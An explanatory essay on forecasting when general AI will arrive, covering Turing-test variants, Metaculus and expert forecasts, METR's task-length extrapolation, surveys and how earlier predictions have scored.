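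Other groups have since varied the test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, which the researchers expected to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), people and models chatted in groups of four for three minutes, and people still sometimes mistook models for humans. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), models imitated one particular person. Five strangers chose some of the imitations at least as often as the person's real replies, but seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. The samples are tiny, but the result is plausible because acquaintances can compare an answer with years of shared history.

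These tests do not settle the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, because they lasted fifteen minutes and used interrogators recruited online, while the bet calls for two-hour sessions with judges whom a committee picks.

### Current forecasts

Forecasts are now mostly about "AGI", which each group defines differently. Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of volunteers, has two questions about it. The first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass a Turing test of the kind used for a lesser Loebner prize, score 90% on Levesque's puzzles about what "it" refers to, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The second, about the "first general AI system", requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on MMLU and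 a set of programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in mainly non-physical occupations. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, adds that the system must do so on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025), a sponsored article from MIT Technology Review Insights, quotes the dates from AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

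The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define this as an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.

The table adds one person from each of the three sides of the dispute about scaling. R&D World quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who expects scaling to succeed. Gary Marcus, who thinks scaling only adds stored patterns, gave a date in his bet with Miles Brundage. Ilya Sutskever, who thinks models need a better way of learning, gave his estimate in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

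| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", as above | August 2028 (median) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system", as above | October 2032 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | AI that outdoes top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 (median), if it arrives before 2100 |
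| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047, if science continues without major disruption |
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | 2028 |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Greg Brockman | spring 2026 | AI that does almost any intellectual task on a computer | "within the next couple years" |
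| Gary Marcus | December 2024 | AI that masters at least eight of ten hard tasks | Not by the end of 2027 |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | In 5 to 20 years, so 2030 to 2045 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives the panel's median chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 as 80%. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI does arrive before 2100, so its answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

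The Metaculus date for weakly general AI has moved in an odd way:

| Date of the prediction | Median forecast | Time still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (Metaculus) | December 2026 | 24 months |
| August 2025 (Metaculus) | April 2027 | 20 months |
| October 2025 (Metaculus) | October 2027 | 24 months |
| July 2026 (Metaculus) | August 2028 | 25 months |

The forecast wait has stayed at about two years while models improved enormously, probably in large part because of the question's wording. It refers to the Loebner Prize, which no longer exists, and it requires someone to show that a single system can do all four things, including an old video game that laboratories have little reason to care about. On the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of "Montezuma's revenge" and the "unified system" requirement. So forecasters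 are partly predicting when someone will bother to run the demonstration.

Short-term changes in these forecasts also deserve little attention. In copies of the other Metaculus question, the median moved seven months earlier in less than three weeks, from April 2033 on 26 February 2026 (Longterm Wiki) to September 2032 on 15 March (Longterm Wiki).

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that when they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year even though there is an 80% chance that superhuman AI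 doesn't arrive then.

*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese commentary by 一色, reports that by December 2025 the group's new model put the Automated Coder at May 2031 and superintelligence at July 2034. It attributes the delay to the new model's inclusion of limits on electricity, data centres and chips. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's own date was 2028, and in August the group said that its timelines had become slightly shorter again. A person's judgement and a model's output are different kinds of forecast, but swings of several years within 18 months show how uncertain these dates are.

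### One assistant, four dates

Suppose a laboratory releases an assistant that people can chat with for two hours without realizing it is a machine. It can complete almost any computer task if the instructions and documents fit into its context window. It prepares better tax returns and contracts than nine in ten professionals. But its weights stay fixed, so after six months in an accounting firm, the only information it has retained from the job is what somebody put into its notes.

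| Definition | Does the assistant meet it? | Date that forecasters give |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a conversation test | Yes | 2025 for the short test, by the end of 2029 for Kurzweil's |
| Does computer-based tasks | Yes | about 2028 (Brockman) |
| Outdoes most professionals in every non-physical occupation | Probably not | 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| Learns a job as a person does | No | 2030 to 2045 (Sutskever) |

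The third answer is uncertain because some occupations depend largely on accumulated experience. A head teacher spends years getting to know the staff and families of one school, and good written answers to single questions don't replace that. The assistant might pass if notes could replace that experience.

On the day of its release, Brockman could say that AGI had arrived on schedule while Sutskever denied that it had arrived, and both would be right by their own definitions. General understanding is closest to the last definition, since it includes keeping what one has learned. Patel forecast almost exactly this in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, giving even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

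The four definitions are also not successive levels. Sutskever's imagined 15-year-old, who knows little but learns eagerly, would meet the last definition on its first day but would not meet the third for years.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The most influential forecasting method of recent years uses data from METR, the organisation that measured how o3 performed on long tasks. METR calculates a model's "time horizon" in four steps:

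1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one.
2. It has the model attempt every task several times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task for people.
4. It reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March. It warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

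The horizon doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 onwards, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute got 4.2 months in May 2026, using the length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, these rates lead to quite different dates:

| Doubling time | A month of work (167 hours) | A year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | early 2027 | late 2027 |
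| 4.2 months | mid-2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | early 2028 | end of 2029 |

A month of work is about 10 times as long as 16 hours, so going from 16 hours to a month takes 3.4 doublings, and going to a year takes 7.

Lifland and colleagues say that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and they call this a huge weakness of the method. They also say that people strongly disagree about whether the trend will speed up as training grows, which can change the forecast date a great deal. The usual horizon requires only a 50% success rate. At 80%, models reached only three hours in April 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

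A more basic problem is that METR's tasks don't test whether an assistant can learn a job, because they are separate from one another and each comes with the information it requires. A year of office work is mostly short tasks, and an employee does December's tasks better because of what they learned in March. A model could reach a horizon of 2,000 hours on separate tasks and still have to relearn the firm's payment limit every morning.

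Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", or how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how fast the uplift minus one doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, that quantity is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, and engineers work three times as fast. This measure is closer to what they want to predict, but it depends on estimates of the speed-up and is also limited to coding.

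### Surveys and comparisons with the brain

Surveys ask people for forecasts directly instead of extrapolating a trend, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when every occupation could be automated. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The median for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

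Comparing computers with the brain has a different weakness, because matching the brain's computation is not enough to produce a general learner. At Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^22 operations in its first 20 years. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took about 6 × 10^23, roughly ten times as many, yet Chinchilla was not a general learner. We may be able to use the comparison to estimate when a brain-like machine becomes affordable, but not when anyone will know how to build one. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity vary too widely to help.

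### How earlier forecasts scored

People have long predicted humanlike AI too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The site also quotes Moravec, who in 1988 expected humanlike abilities by about 2010. Because the site collects incorrect predictions, we can't use it to estimate how often forecasters were right.

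Recent forecasts of test results have mostly erred in the other direction. Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, checked a range of them in October 2026:

| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
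| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 (median) | claimed in September 2026 |

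Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting political events. Todd found that they and the general public underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. His own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most but still far too low.

The last row is the most striking. OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes problem had not been formally validated when Todd wrote, but the certified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. Claude did not produce that proof alone, but the researchers' median was probably still wrong by more than 25 years. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

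He blames two errors for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise while a test is still very hard. Steady progress tends to multiply the score at that stage, so a model that has just gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to reach 8% next than 6%.

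Company leaders have made the opposite mistake. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, another anonymous site, had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted one as correct, the forecast of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Five forecasts are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the site picks the most prominent ones. Todd is less critical of the leaders, and he thinks that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

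*AI 2027* has a better record than its reputation suggests. Todd cites the group's own estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at about $65 billion. The State of AI Report also grades itself, and Lee reports that two of its ten predictions from the previous year came true, five came partly true and three failed. He doubts anyone will be able to grade "AGI 2027", because the report does not define AGI.

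The experts' record is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but it doesn't show that the date is far too late. Most of their worst errors concerned problems whose answers a computer can check, which are the kind models have been trained on most. Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and there has been none. Nobody has a track record in forecasting lasting learning on the job, because there is no long series of scores to extrapolate.

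In September 2026, Patel asked three researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said it depends on how far today's method is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Besides his doubts about generalisation, Beren Millidge named a failure to solve continual learning.

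### Claims that general AI already exists

Some people say that no forecast is needed because AGI is already here. These claims depend on how AGI is defined, and new test results rarely settle them. In the spring of 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. R&D World reports that he meant an agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app was popular only briefly. An AI could meet that standard without learning a job or remembering anything about it afterwards. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

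Brockman's statement that he was "70 to 80% there" is harder to classify because he gave a percentage without naming a scale. The last part may also take longer than the rest.

John Schulman told Patel that when a new model appears, people are amazed and call it AGI, but after about a month of use it starts to feel dumb to them. Then the next model arrives and the cycle repeats. He finds it hard to predict how many more times this will happen.
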